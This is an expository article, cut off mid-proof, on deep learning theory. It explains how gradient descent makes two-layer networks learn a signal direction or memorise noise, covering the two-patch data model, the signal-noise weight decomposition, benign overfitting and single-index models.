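# How neural networks learn feature directions and memorise noise

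## What a feature-learning proof follows during training

Feature-learning analysis is a method in deep learning theory for proving what a neural network learns from its training data. The researcher invents a simple data source in which every input combines a fixed pattern that determines the label with random noise unrelated to the label. A small network is trained by gradient descent on a sample from this source. The researcher then proves how far the network's weights turn towards the pattern and how far towards the noise, and uses this to derive the training loss and the error on new data. Han and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying Optimization and Generalization of Deep Learning via Feature Learning Theory*, call the artificial data source a "sandbox".

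### A small example

Theorists study a simplified version of the task of telling photographs of cars from photographs of cats. Each photograph has a label y, which is +1 for a car and −1 for a cat, and is split into two patches, each written as a list of d numbers. One patch shows the car or the cat. It equals a fixed vector μ for every car and −μ for every cat, and μ is called the feature direction, or signal. The other patch shows background. It is a random vector ξ, called the noise, and each photograph has its own.

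A two-layer network for the task has 2m hidden neurons and one output. Each neuron has a weight vector w, which theorists call a filter because the neuron applies it to each patch in turn. The neuron computes the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ of filter and patch (the sum of the products of matching entries), then applies an activation function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Half of the filters belong to "car" and half to "cat". The output f(x) is the average response of the "car" half minus that of the "cat" half, so a positive output means "car".

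The margin, y·f(x), is positive when the answer is right. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is 0.69 at a margin of zero, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and about 3.05 at a margin of −3. Gradient descent starts from small random weights. At each step, it computes how the average loss over the n training photographs changes with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. But the user cares about the test error, or 0-1 loss, which is the probability that the program mislabels a new photograph. Gradient descent can't minimise this directly because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the number of mistakes, so there is no slope to follow.

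Two different filters can both classify every training photograph correctly. Without the activation function, the score is ⟨w, x₁⟩ + ⟨w, x₂⟩, and we assume the backgrounds contain no trace of μ. The filter w = μ/‖μ‖² gives every photograph, training or new, a score of exactly y. The second filter is w = Σ yᵢξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖², a sum of the training backgrounds in which each carries the sign of its label. With n = 100 and d = 10,000, independent random vectors are almost perpendicular, so training photograph i scores yᵢ give or take about 0.1, and the filter classifies all 100 correctly. A new photograph scores 0 give or take 0.1, so the filter is right only about half the time. Multiplying either filter by ten brings the training loss almost to zero, so the training loss alone can't show whether a filter has learned the car or memorised the backgrounds.

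Large networks have ample capacity for the second kind of solution. They often reach nearly 100% accuracy on their training data, yet many predict well on new data. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and call overfitting harmful when the test error ends up clearly above the best achievable. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied which data lead gradient descent to each outcome. They found that the outcome depends on the number of examples n and on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d), where σ_p is the standard deviation of each noise coordinate and σ_p√d is the typical length of a noise vector.

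### The kernel regime

An older body of theory already guarantees that gradient descent can fit the training data, and sometimes that the result predicts well. It replaces the network by its straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a long list of numbers that depends on the input x and the random starting weights, and it stays the same throughout training. Training only changes the coefficient on each entry, so the problem is linear in fixed features and has none of the difficulties of a non-convex loss. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the "neural tangent kernel", which gives the regime its name.

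The approximation holds when the weights barely move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training and traced it to a choice of scale. If a model's output is zero at the start and is multiplied by a large factor α, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α to fit the data, and the gradient hardly changes over so short a distance. Very wide networks with a standard initialisation also train lazily, because negligible changes in a huge number of weights add up to a substantial change in the output. However, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that even an infinitely wide network's features change during training if the last layer is scaled in proportion to 1/width instead of the older 1/√width.

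*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) credits kernel theory with explaining why extra parameters help optimisation and how a model can fit its training data completely and still generalise. But the theory does not explain how filters come to point in useful directions, since its proofs work by showing that the filters stay close to where they started. In the car example, ⟨w, μ⟩ would keep roughly its random initial value throughout training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, likewise says that a lazy-training theorem may explain convergence at large width but not feature learning.

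Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the difference in an experiment. They generated data from a network of three ReLU neurons and trained a second network on it, using two-dimensional inputs so that they could plot the path of every filter. With small starting weights, the filters moved until they lined up with the three true directions, whereas with large ones they hardly moved. Both runs reached almost zero training loss, but when the researchers repeated the comparison in 100 dimensions, test performance got worse as the starting weights grew.

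How much worse a lazy network performs depends on the task. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, considered polynomials of degree k in d variables that depend on only r directions. A kernel method needs about dᵏ examples to learn them, while gradient descent that first learns the directions needs about d²r + drᵏ. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and k = 4, that is a trillion examples against two million, ignoring constants. The result assumes Gaussian inputs, one large step on the first layer followed by training of only the output weights, and a target whose average curvature reveals all r directions, so it shows that the gap can exist more than it describes ordinary training. On real images the gap is smaller but still clear. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation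 in Deep Learning*, measured 96.08% test accuracy for a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 74.21% for the kernel version of a narrower network of the same depth. They describe kernel training as feature selection, because it only combines ready-made features, and reserve "feature learning" for training that shapes the features.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition under which lazy networks do have evolving features. But it acknowledges that the hidden-layer representation of a lazy network with one hidden layer stays random and fixed. That representation is what matters for the proofs described here.

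### Alignment as a stand-in for loss

Feature-learning proofs start from the fact that each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training patch to a filter. In the car example those patches are ±μ and the backgrounds ξ₁, …, ξₙ, so a filter can move in only n + 1 directions, however large d is. All n photographs push it along μ, while only photograph i pushes it along ξᵢ. But a background can be much longer than μ, and a longer patch gives a stronger push. Signal learning is growth in a filter's alignment with μ, and noise memorisation is growth in its alignment with some ξᵢ.

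These alignments determine the training loss, because on training photograph i the network computes only ⟨w, ±μ⟩ and ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ for each filter. On a new photograph, the signal term is the same, but the noise term involves a background that was not in the training data. Cao and colleagues describe two cases. If some filters align strongly with μ and all alignments with the training noise stay small, training loss and test loss are both small. If the noise alignments are large and the signal alignments are small, the training loss is still small but the test loss is large.

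Bu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning*, write in their survey of related work that researchers examine how well a network reconstructs feature directions and how far it memorises noise as "a proxy for training or 0-1 loss convergence". The 0-1 loss depends on the ratio of signal to noise, because an answer is right or wrong according to which term is larger. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) accordingly treats test error as the probability that the noise term outweighs the signal term. The logistic loss also depends on the absolute size of the terms. Doubling all the filters of a ReLU network changes no answer, but it doubles every margin and so changes the logistic loss.

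The proof doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting point. In the kernel regime, the distance between final and initial weights remains bounded by a constant, whereas in the analysis of Cao and colleagues it can grow as a power of the number of filters m. However, measuring alignment with μ requires knowing μ. Researchers know it for artificial data because they put it there, but no one can write it down for a real photograph of a car.

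### From one inner product to a full decomposition

Long before deep learning, the classical convergence proof for the perceptron, a linear classifier, followed an inner product through training. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) extended this approach to two-layer networks in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*. They assumed that a linear classifier w* separates the data perfectly and that training uses one example at a time. They proved that the inner product between the network's weights and a stacked copy of w* grows at least in proportion to the number of updates t, while the length of the weight vector grows no faster than about √t. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the updates must stop. Neither the bound on t nor the bound on the 0-1 loss that they derive from it depends on the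 number of neurons. The loss bound follows because a network trained with few updates is a function of few examples, and such functions generalise. The proof tracks only this one alignment and does not treat noise separately.

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, studied data with two patterns, some inputs containing both. One pattern is easy to fit but noisy, so a network needs many examples to learn it well. The other needs a more complex classifier but has little noise, so a network can memorise it from a few examples. With a small learning rate, the network memorises the second pattern early and then learns almost nothing about the first from inputs that contain both. With a large learning rate, it learns the noisy pattern first and the other after the rate drops. Li, Wei and Ma tested this by adding an easily memorised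 patch of 7 × 7 pixels to most of the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these images at a small learning rate reached 70% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 83% after training on the unaltered data set.

Li and colleagues' proof also splits the weights in two, but differently from later work. One part is the accumulated gradients, and the other is the accumulated random noise that the training algorithm injects. Allen-Zhu and Li objected that the argument remains within kernel theory, though Li and colleagues had stressed that their kernel changes during training. Both have a point. The kernel does change, but mainly because the injected noise switches neurons on and off, and no filter turns steadily towards a feature.

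In Allen-Zhu and Li's work, the filters do turn. They gave each class more than one feature (a car has wheels and headlights) and added Gaussian noise to the patches. In their simplest illustration, the network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. Those examples then have large margins and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn another feature from, so it memorises them through their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

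Cao and colleagues write each filter as its starting value plus a multiple of μ and multiples of the training noise vectors. They then follow the multipliers, γ for the signal and ρ for the noise. The inner product of a filter with a noise vector can rise and fall during training because the noise vectors overlap slightly. The multipliers are far easier to bound over thousands of steps, because γ never decreases and each ρ either only increases or only decreases.

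### The order of a proof

A proof in the style of Cao and colleagues proceeds as follows.

1. Fix the data source and the network, and state how large d must be compared with n and m, how small the starting weights are and how small the learning rate is.
2. Show that a random training set is almost certainly a typical one: both labels are common, the noise vectors have nearly equal lengths, and they are nearly perpendicular to one another.
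3. Split every filter into its starting value, a signal part and noise parts, and translate gradient descent into update rules for γ and ρ.
4. Bound these coefficients for the whole of training, so that none of them can run away.
5. Analyse the early stage. The output is still close to zero, every training example pulls with roughly equal force, and the update rules become simple enough to compare growth rates. Either γ reaches a constant size while the noise coefficients are still tiny, or the reverse happens.
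6. Analyse the late stage, in which well-fitted examples stop pulling. Show that the gap from the early stage persists and that the training loss falls below any chosen ε at some step before a stated deadline.
7. Draw a new example, compare its signal term with its noise term, and bound the test loss or the probability of a wrong label.

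## Setting up the data and the network

A theorem about training applies only to the data and network it specifies, so a feature-learning proof begins by specifying both. Many of these proofs start from the model of Cao and colleagues or a close variant, which turns the example of cars and cats into a precise procedure for generating data.

### The two-patch data model

The recipe for one example has three steps.

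1. Choose the label y, +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. Draw d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ_p, and subtract the part of the resulting vector that lies along μ. The remainder is the noise ξ.
3. Set one patch to yμ and the other to ξ.

ξ has the distribution N(0, σ_p²(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)). Subtracting μμᵀ/‖μ‖² makes ξ exactly perpendicular to μ. Moving a filter along μ therefore changes its response to the signal patch but not to any noise patch, which removes many cross terms from the later calculations.

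The signal patch determines the label, so a perfect classifier exists, and any error on new data means that training failed to find it. A single vector μ represents everything that identifies a car, though later models give each class several features.

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the recipe in two ways. First, the component along μ is no longer subtracted from the noise, so the noise is an ordinary Gaussian vector with a small random component in that direction. A filter equal to μ then has a response of ‖μ‖² to a signal patch and a random response of typical size σ_p‖μ‖ to a noise patch. The noise response must stay below the signal response for all n training examples at once, so the theorem requires ‖μ‖² to exceed σ_p² by a factor of order log n.

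Second, some labels are wrong. The true label ŷ sets the sign of the signal patch, and the recorded label y differs from ŷ with probability p. The theorem requires p to be below a small constant. The lowest achievable test error is now p, because nobody can predict which labels will be wrong.

Wrong labels also force a network to memorise some noise to fit every training label. If a photograph of a car is labelled "cat", its signal patch is still +μ, as for every other car, so a network that relies on the signal will classify it as a car. The network can match the recorded label only if the photograph's own background outweighs the signal. If all the labels were correct, the network could fit them using μ alone.

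### The network

Write w_{j,r} for filter number r among the m filters of class j, where j is +1 for "car" and −1 for "cat". The output on an input with patches x₁ and x₂ is

f(x) = F₊₁(x) − F₋₁(x), with F_j(x) = (1/m) Σᵣ [σ(⟨w_{j,r}, x₁⟩) + σ(⟨w_{j,r}, x₂⟩)],

where σ is the activation function. (The symbols σ_p and σ₀, with subscripts, are standard deviations.) The starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with a small standard deviation σ₀. With clean labels, a step of size η changes a filter w of class j by

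(η/nm) Σᵢ gᵢ · [σ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩) · jμ + σ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩) · jyᵢξᵢ].

The factor gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(marginᵢ)) scales example i's contribution to the gradient. It falls from about one half at the start of training towards zero as the network fits the example. The derivative σ′ is zero when the filter does not respond to the patch.

Each simplification in this network makes the formula easier to analyse.

The network applies each filter to both patches and adds the responses, so its output doesn't depend on which patch holds the signal. A fully connected network would have separate weights for the two positions and would have to learn μ in each.

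The second-layer weights, which connect the filters to the output, stay fixed at +1/m and −1/m, so the direction of every push is known in advance. For a correctly labelled example, the signal term points along jμ, which moves "car" filters towards μ and "cat" filters towards −μ. Even a "car" filter that starts out pointing the wrong way moves towards μ, because it responds to the signal patches of cats, −μ, and training weakens that response. A wrongly labelled example reverses the signal term and pushes "car" filters towards −μ. The noise term points along ξᵢ if example i belongs to the filter's class and along −ξᵢ otherwise. If the second-layer weights could change sign during training, these directions could reverse.

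The network has no bias terms (added constants), so multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Cao and colleagues use this property in the late stage of the proof to show that the training loss keeps falling.

**The activation function.** Cao and colleagues use the ReLU raised to a power q > 2. With q = 3, a filter that responds twice as strongly to a patch receives four times the push, so small differences between the random starting weights widen quickly. The proof then only needs to follow the filter with the best start. The ordinary ReLU gives every responding filter the same push, so no filter grows much faster than the others. Kou and colleagues therefore had to control all the filters together, but their result covers the activation people use in practice and needs far fewer dimensions. For q = 3, the theorem of Cao and colleagues requires d to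 be at least of order m⁴n⁴, which is 10¹² for 100 examples and 10 filters per class. For the ReLU, the requirement is of order n², or 10,000, provided that the signal is not too strong. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

The SNR, ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d), is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise vector. In high dimension, almost every noise vector is close to this typical length. Vershynin (2025) shows in the second edition of *High-Dimensional Probability* that the length of a standard Gaussian vector typically differs from √d by only a constant amount, however large d is. At d = 10,000 and σ_p = 1, nearly all noise vectors have lengths between 98 and 102. A single number can therefore describe the noise level of the whole training set. With these values, a signal of length 10 gives an SNR of 0.1.

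The update formula shows why this ratio matters. Moving a filter along μ raises its response to μ in proportion to ‖μ‖², and moving it along ξᵢ raises its response to ξᵢ in proportion to ‖ξᵢ‖², which is about σ_p²d. With the ReLU, about half of the examples move a given filter along μ at any moment, while only one example moves it along each ξᵢ. Early in training, the response to the signal therefore grows about n·SNR²/2 times as fast as the response to one noise vector. With 100 examples and an SNR of 0.1, it grows about half as fast.

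Kou and colleagues require n·SNR² to be small, so their theorem covers networks that fit each training background faster than they learn the signal. These networks can still have a low test error because the memorised backgrounds barely overlap with new ones.

### Why independent noise vectors hardly overlap

The overlap of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Vershynin shows that the squared cosine between two independent random directions in d dimensions averages exactly 1/d. At d = 10,000 the typical cosine is therefore 0.01, an angle of about 89.4 degrees, so the two directions are nearly orthogonal. Among the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 noise vectors, the largest cosine is typically about 0.04.

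A new noise vector overlaps more with the span of all 100 earlier ones than with any single one. Cook (2019) estimates this larger overlap in the blog post *random projection*. The 100 vectors span a 100-dimensional subspace, which by symmetry we can take to be the first 100 coordinates. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, so about 1% of it falls in the first 100. The cosine of the angle between the vector and the subspace is the square root of that share, or about 0.1. With more vectors, the overlap is no longer small. For 10,000 vectors in 20,000 dimensions, the share is one half and the angle is 45 degrees.

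| Overlap at d = 10,000 | Typical cosine |
|---|---|
| Two independent noise vectors | 0.01 |
| The closest pair among 100 | 0.04 |
| A new vector and the span of 100 others | 0.1 |

The proof uses these facts in two places. The first is training. When example k pushes a filter along ξₖ, the filter's response to ξᵢ also changes, by about 1% as much as its response to ξₖ. One such disturbance is harmless, but example i receives 99 of them. If their signs are random, they add up to about 10% of the effect of the example's own push. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 99%, and we can no longer tell which example the filter has memorised. We can't assume random signs, because the strength of each push depends on the same noise vectors. The proof therefore allows for the worst case, in which the total disturbance is of order n/√d, and keeps it small by requiring d to be larger than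 n², which is the source of the n² in Kou and colleagues' theorem. Our example of 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions illustrates the idea but doesn't meet the requirement once the logarithms are included.

The second place is the test error. A filter built entirely from memorised backgrounds lies in their span, and the projection of a new background onto that span has only a tenth of the background's length. The memorising filter in the earlier example therefore gave new photographs scores close to zero. A fairly weak response to the signal can outweigh such a small contribution from the background.

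The requirement on d is sufficient but apparently not necessary. In a simulation, Kou and colleagues trained 10 filters per class on 20 examples with d = 100, ‖μ‖ = 5, σ_p = 1 and p = 0.1. n² was therefore 400, four times d, and a new noise vector had an overlap of about 0.45 with the training noise. The training loss still went to zero, and the test error reached 0.1, the lowest possible value. The SNR was 0.5, so the signal was strong enough to make up for the overlaps. A later section discusses how closely the assumptions resemble real data.

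### Gaussian inputs with a hidden direction

Much of the theory of feature learning uses a different data source. In a single-index model, the whole input x is a standard Gaussian vector with d coordinates, and the label depends only on the inner product of x with an unknown unit vector θ. For example, the label may be y = φ(⟨θ, x⟩) plus noise, where φ is called the link function. A multi-index model has several hidden directions. In a teacher–student model, a fixed "teacher" function produces the labels and the network is the "student".

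The input has no separate signal patch and is the sum of a part along θ, typically of length about 1, and a perpendicular part of length about √d that has no effect on the label. The ratio of the first length to the second therefore stays near 1/√d, whereas in the two-patch model a researcher can choose ‖μ‖ freely and study the effect of a stronger signal.

We can use the single-index model to study how many examples a network needs to find a hidden direction, and how that number depends on the link function. This question is almost trivial in the two-patch model, because multiplying the sum of the two patches by the label and averaging over the training set gives μ plus noise that tends to cancel. In the single-index model with a link function such as φ(z) = z² − 1, averaging yx gives zero, because θ and −θ produce the same labels.

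Theorists measure the difficulty by the information exponent k. This is the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, that appears when they expand φ in Hermite polynomials, the natural family of polynomials for Gaussian variables. It is 1 for a function with a linear trend, 2 for z² − 1 and 3 for z³ − 3z. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, explain how such an exponent sets the number of examples:

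- A random starting filter of length 1 has an alignment of about d^(−1/2) with θ.
- The average gradient has a component along θ proportional to that alignment raised to the power k − 1, or d^(−(k−1)/2).
- The gradient from a single example has length about √d, nearly all of it in irrelevant directions. Its typical alignment with θ is therefore only d^(−k/2).
- Averaging over n examples improves this by a factor of √n. To beat the alignment d^(−1/2) of a random vector, n must be at least about d^(k−1).

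For z³ − 3z at d = 10,000, that is 100 million examples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, needs roughly this many steps.

Other training methods need fewer examples because they can transform the label first. The generative exponent s is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is 1 for z³ − 3z and at most 2 for any polynomial. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that SGD that uses each example twice needs about d^(s−1) examples, or d if that is larger. Chen and colleagues designed a gradient-based method that needs only about d^(s/2) examples, again with a minimum of d, which matches a known lower bound for a broad class of algorithms. For z³ − 3z, both methods need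 about 10,000 examples instead of 100 million. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports that about d examples are enough for a generic target with several hidden directions.

These results concern the part of the weights that lines up with θ. Demir and Doğan (2026) studied the remaining part in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*. They split each neuron's weight vector into a part inside the teacher subspace (the span of the hidden directions) and a part perpendicular to that subspace. The split resembles the signal-noise decomposition, but it does not give each training example its own coefficient.

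Demir and Doğan proved that training adds structure to the complement, not just random noise. Each step adds a multiple of the same irrelevant vector to every neuron's weights, and the multiples depend on the same prediction error, so the complement parts of different neurons become correlated. On a new input, the neurons' responses to irrelevant content then rise and fall together instead of averaging out, which makes the predictions noisier. In simulations with 1,000 input dimensions and 1,000 neurons, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records these correlations reached about 63, compared with about 4 for the random starting weights.

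In a smaller simulation with ReLU neurons, freezing the directions of the complement parts gave a lower test error than training them. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it because, as Demir and Doğan point out, freezing also stopped the complement parts from growing longer. Their theorems assume a smoother activation than the ReLU, but they do train the second layer, which Cao and colleagues hold fixed. In simulations, the teacher-aligned part of the first layer quickly lined up with the second-layer weights, an interaction that the two-patch proofs leave out.

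Demir and Doğan's analysis can't address memorisation because it uses a fresh example at every step. Noise from past examples builds up in the weights, but those examples are never reused, so storing them has no benefit. Memorisation can still be studied with Gaussian inputs. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses single-index data with noisy labels and reuses the same examples throughout training. The network first learns the hidden direction, with almost no gap between training and test error. Much later, after a time proportional to the number of neurons, it fits the label noise and loses the direction. Its training error falls to zero and its test error rises to that of a kernel method.

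Montanari and Urbani obtained this picture with a technique from statistical physics. They first replace the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance, and even then the technique becomes exact only as n and d go to infinity. They support the picture with two simpler rigorous results. The two-patch model allows a full proof for finite n, d and m, up to unspecified constants. The proof is possible because each example's noise sits in its own patch and is almost perpendicular to the noise of every other example, so researchers can track how much of it each filter has memorised.

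## Splitting the weights into signal and noise

In the two-patch model, gradient descent moves a filter only along μ and the training backgrounds ξ₁, …, ξₙ. Cao and colleagues use this fact to write each filter in a form that shows what it has learned. Start from the random filter w⁽⁰⁾, add up t gradient steps, and collect all the multiples of μ in one term and all the multiples of each ξᵢ in another. For a filter of class j, this gives the signal-noise decomposition:

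w⁽ᵗ⁾ = w⁽⁰⁾ + j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖².

Each filter has one signal coefficient γ and n noise coefficients ρᵢ, all starting at zero. With 10 filters per class, 100 examples and 10,000 dimensions, the proof tracks 2,020 coefficients instead of 200,000 weights.

Dividing by the squared lengths puts the coefficients on the same scale as the filter's responses. If ‖μ‖ = 2 and a "car" filter has moved by 0.5μ, then γ = 2, and the filter's response to μ has also risen by 2. The factor j is there because "cat" filters learn the signal by moving towards −μ.

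When d is larger than n, the vectors μ, ξ₁, …, ξₙ are linearly independent with probability 1, so there is only one way to split a filter like this. The update rules for the coefficients then follow from the gradient step by matching terms:

γ ← γ + (η‖μ‖²/nm) · Σᵢ gᵢ·σ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩)

ρᵢ ← ρᵢ + jyᵢ · (η‖ξᵢ‖²/nm) · gᵢ·σ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩)

As before, gᵢ shrinks as the network fits example i. The rule for γ sums over all the examples, whereas the rule for ρᵢ uses only example i.

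### Coefficients that move in one direction

Nothing in the rule for γ can be negative, so γ never decreases. In the rule for ρᵢ, the only factor that can be negative is jyᵢ, which is +1 when example i belongs to the filter's class and −1 when it doesn't. A "car" filter's ρ can therefore only rise for photographs labelled "car" and only fall for photographs labelled "cat".

The inner product ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ does not behave so well. It equals

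⟨w⁽⁰⁾, ξᵢ⟩ + ρᵢ + Σₖ≠ᵢ ρₖ·⟨ξₖ, ξᵢ⟩/‖ξₖ‖²,

and the last sum depends on what the filter has memorised about the other photographs. Suppose that two car backgrounds have the same length and a cosine of −0.01, and that a "car" filter starts with a response of 0.01 to the first. If the filter then memorises the second until ρ₂ = 3, its response to the first falls by 0.03, to −0.02. The filter no longer responds to the first background at all, although ρ₁ has not changed.

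A proof can establish a fact about the coefficients once and rely on it afterwards. For example, if γ has reached 2 by some step, it is at least 2 at every later step. The interference between backgrounds remains, but in a separate error term. Cao and colleagues show that the change in ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ since the start differs from ρᵢ by at most 8nα·√(log(4n²/δ)/d), where δ is the probability that the training set is atypical, α = 4 log T\*, and T\* is the longest training time the theorem allows. The change in ⟨w, μ⟩ equals jγ exactly, because they define the noise to be perpendicular to μ.

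This error bound assumes that no coefficient has grown beyond α in size, and the proof that none does relies on the error bound. Cao and colleagues get out of the circle by induction, assuming both statements up to one step and proving them for the next. The coefficients limit their own growth in two ways:

- A rising ρᵢ improves the fit to example i. Once it passes α/2, gᵢ is so small (roughly 1/T\* or less) that even T\* further steps can't carry ρᵢ past α. The same reasoning applies to γ.
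- A falling ρᵢ lowers the filter's response to ξᵢ. As soon as the response is negative, σ′ is zero and ρᵢ stops. Starting responses are tiny, so it stops almost at once.

The induction requires the dimension d to be at least 1024·log(4n²/δ)·α²n². For 100 examples, a failure probability of 1% and only 10,000 steps, that is about 2 × 10¹¹ dimensions. The number is this large more because the proof uses generous constants than because the network requires so many dimensions.

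Later work has kept this part of the analysis. For example, *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR* (2025) uses the same decomposition for a different training method and also begins by proving that γ and ρ stay below a logarithmic bound.

### Stage 1: a race between signal and noise

The update rules still cannot be solved one at a time. The factor gᵢ depends on the margin of example i, which depends on all 2m filters, so each coefficient influences all the others. Cao and colleagues deal with this by dividing training into two stages.

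In stage 1, every gᵢ starts at about one half and stays above a constant until some coefficient reaches a size of about 1. Until then, constant upper and lower bounds can replace gᵢ in the proof, which removes the link between the coefficients.

Let A be the strongest response to the signal among the filters of one class, and let B be the strongest response to one particular training background among the filters of its class. For the activation max(0, z)^q, the derivative is qz^(q−1). Apart from constants, the rules become

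A ← A + ‖μ‖²·A^(q−1) and B ← B + (‖ξ‖²/n)·B^(q−1).

The constants dropped from both rules include the learning rate, the number of filters and gᵢ. The rule for A also omits a factor of about one half. The rule for B keeps the factor 1/n because a single example drives B's growth. A starts at about σ₀‖μ‖ and B at about σ₀‖ξ‖, since a random filter responds more strongly to a longer vector.

For q = 3 in continuous time, A grows at the rate ‖μ‖²A², so 1/A falls at the constant rate ‖μ‖². It has to fall from 1/(σ₀‖μ‖) to about 1, so learning the signal takes a time of about 1/(σ₀‖μ‖³). The same calculation for B gives a time of about n/(σ₀‖ξ‖³).

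Now let n = 100, ‖ξ‖ = 1 and σ₀ = 0.01. Whatever the signal, each background needs about 100/0.01 = 10,000 time units. A signal of length 0.5 needs 1/(0.01 × 0.125) = 800, so it wins easily. A signal of length 0.1 needs 1/(0.01 × 0.001) = 100,000, and the noise wins. The noise time divided by the signal time is

n‖μ‖³/‖ξ‖³ = n·SNR³,

which is 12.5 for the stronger signal and 0.1 for the weaker one. The two times are equal when the signal has a length of about 0.215.

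For general q, the ratio is n·SNR^q. Two of the q factors of length come from the squared length in the update rule, and the other q − 2 come from the starting response. The initial scale σ₀ cancels out of the ratio. When q = 3, halving σ₀ doubles both times but doesn't change whether the network learns the signal or the noise first.

The slower response has barely grown when the faster one reaches 1, because with q = 3 a response grows much faster as it gets larger. The response to the stronger signal takes 400 time units to double from 0.005 to 0.01, but only 4 to double from 0.5 to 1. When it reaches 1, the response to a background has grown only from 0.0100 to 0.0109. With the weaker signal, the signal response has grown only from 0.0010 to 0.0011 by the time the responses to the backgrounds reach 1.

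Filters compete in the same way. If one filter's signal response starts 10% below the largest, it has reached only about 0.04 when the largest reaches 1.

Cao and colleagues prove versions of both outcomes. In one, the largest γ in each class reaches 2 while every ρ is still at most σ₀σ_p√d/2, about half a typical starting response to noise. In the other, every training background has a filter with ρᵢ of at least 2 while every γ is still of the order of σ₀‖μ‖, up to logarithms. Neither result covers a range of signal strengths between the two. Cao and colleagues draw this range as a slim band, which is accurate in the limit of large n and d because only logarithmic factors separate its edges, but the range is wide for a small problem. With 100 examples, 10 filters per class, a failure probability of 1% and the starting values above, the condition for signal learning requires n·SNR³ to exceed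 an unspecified constant times 1.6 million. The worked example with a ratio of 12.5 therefore illustrates the mechanism, but the theorem does not cover it.

The rigorous version must also account for interference. In the earlier example, memorising one background switched off a filter's response to another before the second could be memorised. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues require σ₀ to be large enough that interference removes at most 40% of the starting response that matters for each background. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) imposes a condition of the same form for private training, which adds random noise to the gradients to protect individual examples. It tracks the same two growing quantities, A and B, but corrects each for the privacy noise accumulated so far.

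### Stage 2: the loss falls and the gap remains

Once some responses are of order 1, gᵢ shrinks for the examples that the network fits well, and a constant no longer approximates it. The proof still has to show that the training loss becomes as small as desired and that the slower-growing component, signal or noise, doesn't catch up. If the signal grew faster, for example, this means showing that the noise component stays smaller.

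The loss is not a convex function of the weights, so the standard guarantee that gradient descent reaches a minimum doesn't apply. Cao and colleagues instead pick a reference network W\* with filters

w\* = w⁽⁰⁾ + 2qm·log(2q/ε)·jμ/‖μ‖²,

which is the starting network plus a large amount of signal. They show that each gradient step brings the weights closer to W\* unless the loss is already small. The argument, adapted from one by Ji and Telgarsky for networks with q = 1, has five steps.

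1. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^q, a property called homogeneity. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives ⟨∇f(W), W⟩ = q·f(W).
2. Some filter in each class has γ ≥ 2 at the end of stage 1, and γ never decreases. Adding more signal would therefore still raise every training margin, and yᵢ⟨∇f(W, xᵢ), W\*⟩ is at least q·log(2q/ε) for every example throughout stage 2.
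3. The logistic loss is convex as a function of the margin. Combined with the first two steps, this gives ⟨∇L(W), W − W\*⟩ ≥ q·L(W) − ε/2, where L is the training loss.
4. One gradient step of size η therefore reduces the squared distance to W\* by at least (2q − 1)·η·L(W) − ηε. The factor would be 2q for an infinitely small step, and the learning rate is small enough for the correction to cost no more than η·L(W).
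5. A squared distance can't become negative. If it is D² at the start of stage 2, then the average loss over the next N steps is at most D²/((2q − 1)ηN) + ε/(2q − 1).

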